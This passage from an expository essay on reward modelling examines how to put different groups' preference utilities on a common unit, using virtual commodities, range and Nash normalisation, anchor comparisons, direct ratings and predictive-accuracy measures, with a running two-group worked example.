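Caradonna and Raines derive comparability from changes that benefit everyone. Suppose each person's utility is an amount of money plus some function of everything else. Giving anyone one more dollar then raises their utility by 1, so a dollar can serve as a common unit. Caradonna and Raines extend this idea to situations without money. They define a "virtual commodity" as a family of changes $\varphi_t$, where adding $t_1$ units and then $t_2$ has the same effect as adding $t_1 + t_2$ at once. A set of utilities is interpersonally comparable if one such commodity satisfies

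$$u_g(\varphi_t(p)) = u_g(p) + t$$

for every group $g$, every starting point $p$ and every feasible amount $t$.

In the example, $p$ can be a lottery over the three responses, and the commodity can be a shift of probability towards z. Let $a$ be the share of the shifted probability that comes from x, with the rest coming from y. For each unit of probability shifted, A gains $2 - 3a$ points and B gains $0.8 - (1-a) = a - 0.2$. Both groups gain as long as $a$ is between 0.2 and 0.67. To make the shift worth one unit to each group, we divide each group's scores by its gain, so

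$$c = \frac{2 - 3a}{a - 0.2}.$$

| $a$ | A's gain | B's gain | $c$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11 | y |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | z |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | x |

All three rows meet the definition of a common unit, and they lead to three different choices. We can get any positive value of $c$ by varying $a$. This is why Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. Each set of weights corresponds to a different change that we could treat as worth the same to everyone.

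Relative utilitarianism appears as a special case when everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes. The unit is then a shift of probability from the shared worst outcome to the shared best one. Moving all the probability from one to the other raises everybody's utility by the same amount, so all the ranges are equal. Groups A and B don't agree in this way, since A's favourite is B's least favourite. (If they did agree on the best response, the developer could just serve it.)

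Nash welfare, the product of everyone's gains over a zero point, uses another kind of unit. If the zero point is a shared worst outcome, halving the chance of every other outcome halves everyone's average gain, which lowers the natural logarithm of each gain by the same 0.69. The logarithms then have a common unit, and adding them ranks lotteries exactly as multiplying the gains does. This version needs only a shared worst outcome, such as a page of gibberish, which is easier to find than a shared best one.

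Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, these two kinds of unit and combinations of them are the only ones. That rules out many alternatives, such as adding the squares of everyone's scores. They say that choosing among the remaining units takes further economic or ethical considerations.

Sometimes no common unit exists. If B scored z at 1/3 instead of 0.8, the two groups' preferences would be exactly opposed, and no shift of probability could be worth a positive amount to both. This approach therefore fails when the conflict between groups is total, which is when a developer most needs a way to weigh one group against the other. Even when a unit exists, Caradonna and Raines claim only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as sharing it, not that a unit feels the same to each person.

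### Collecting other kinds of evidence

A developer could measure response times as well as choices. Response times share a unit, the second, but they are a poor guide to preference strength across annotators because people read at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that even a full ranking of comparisons by strength determines a utility function only up to its unit and zero. Their measure of how well a model has learned preference strength is unaffected by rescaling, so a model could get a perfect score whatever its unit was.

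Developers can also ask people to rate responses directly, but Kaufmann and colleagues note that this takes extra effort and relies on people's ability to judge the strength of their own preferences. A scale from 0 to 10 doesn't guarantee a common unit either. If each person gives 10 to the best response they can imagine and 0 to the worst, they have done range normalisation in their heads. A developer who then divides each person's ratings by their standard deviation, to correct for differences in how people use the scale, is doing variance normalisation. Both may be reasonable, but they involve the same ethical judgements as before.

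A more direct approach is to find an anchor, a pair of outcomes whose difference seems to matter equally to both groups. Suppose everyone compares a correct answer $h$ with a wrong answer $k$ to the same factual question. Since fitted scores are utilities multiplied by β, dividing by the gap for the anchor removes β:

$$\frac{r_g(s) - r_g(t)}{r_g(h) - r_g(k)} = \frac{u_g(s) - u_g(t)}{u_g(h) - u_g(k)}.$$

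If the anchor's gap is 4 points for A and 2 for B, then $c$ is 2 and z wins. In his study of biochemists, Allison similarly assumed that at least one effect was the same for men and women.

Unlike the raw sum, this method doesn't give a group more weight for choosing consistently. It assumes that each group chooses as consistently between $h$ and $k$ as between the disputed responses, which may be false if factual questions are easier to judge. It also assumes that a correct answer matters equally to both groups, and the choice of anchor can decide the result. Treating the gap between x and y in the example as equal for both groups would give a $c$ of 3 and select z. Using the gap between x and z instead would give 1.25, where x and z tie, and using the gap between z and y would give 10, where z and y tie.

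MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a more extreme case, comparing average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average well-being, with total utilitarianism, which ranks them by total well-being. If we assume that the stakes are equal under both theories in worlds with one person, the total theory dominates nearly every real decision, because it multiplies those stakes by billions of people. If we assume that they are equal in worlds with $10^{100}$ people, the average theory dominates instead.

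In practice, the pairs on which groups most plausibly have equal stakes are often those on which everyone agrees, where scores are unreliable. If A's members choose the correct answer 99.9% of the time and B's 99%, their score gaps are 6.9 and 4.6. A difference of nine mistakes in a thousand comparisons would then make B's points worth 1.5 times as much as A's. A milder shared preference, such as for a slightly faster reply, would probably give better estimates.

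Money is the most familiar anchor, but a willingness to pay $100 means different things for rich and poor people. Economists often adjust for prices by converting each household's utility into the amount of money that would buy it at fixed reference prices, but this may not help. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax reforms that initially raise the same revenue. Adding the money amounts favours one reform, while adding utilities that do have a common unit favours the other. The money amounts in this example share no common unit, even though the reference prices are the same for everyone.

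For separately trained reward models, a few anchors seem more useful than any single one, because a rough range for $c$ can be enough to choose a response.

### Comparing how well the models predict

Some methods replace utility with something that is easier to compare. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and lets a language model guess the rest. They define a person's "supervision utility" as one minus the average squared error of the labels, with no error where a human has supplied the label. If $\hat p_j$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first response in comparison $j$, $Y_j$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, and there are $M$ comparisons, then

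$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{unlabelled}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_j - Y_j)^2\big].$$

The method buys the labels that most improve a welfare function of these numbers, with extra weight on people whose preferences are poorly predicted or who belong to a priority group. In tests on simulated personas, policies trained only on the language model's guesses had lower predictive quality than policies trained only on true labels. Human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of that gap.

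Accuracy has a real unit and a real zero, so adding it up across people or protecting the person with the least accuracy makes sense without any further convention. It seems the right thing to measure when deciding where to spend a labelling budget. But it doesn't measure how well the resulting policy treats anyone. A developer could predict both groups' choices perfectly and then give everyone x, B's least favourite response.

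Choice consistency also affects accuracy. A's members choose x over y 95% of the time, and B's choose y over x 73% of the time. Even if the predicted probabilities are exactly right, the expected squared error is 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. B therefore looks worse served only because its members' choices are harder to predict. A rule that prioritizes the group with the lowest score would send more labels to B.

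The same applies to fairness constraints on reward models. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training reward models to rank responses equally well for different demographic groups. One of its constraints, demographic parity, limits the difference between groups in the average probability that the model gives to the response people chose. On a dataset about employment, training with this constraint reduced the difference from 0.037 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. This is a sensible check that a model hasn't neglected some groups' data.

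If groups differ in consistency, perfectly accurate models would fail a constraint meant to equalise predictive performance. On the pair x and y, the average probability given to the chosen response would be 0.91 for A and 0.61 for B. To equalise these numbers, training would have to shrink A's score gaps, stretch B's, or both. If a developer then added the two groups' scores, the constraint would also have changed the exchange rate between them.
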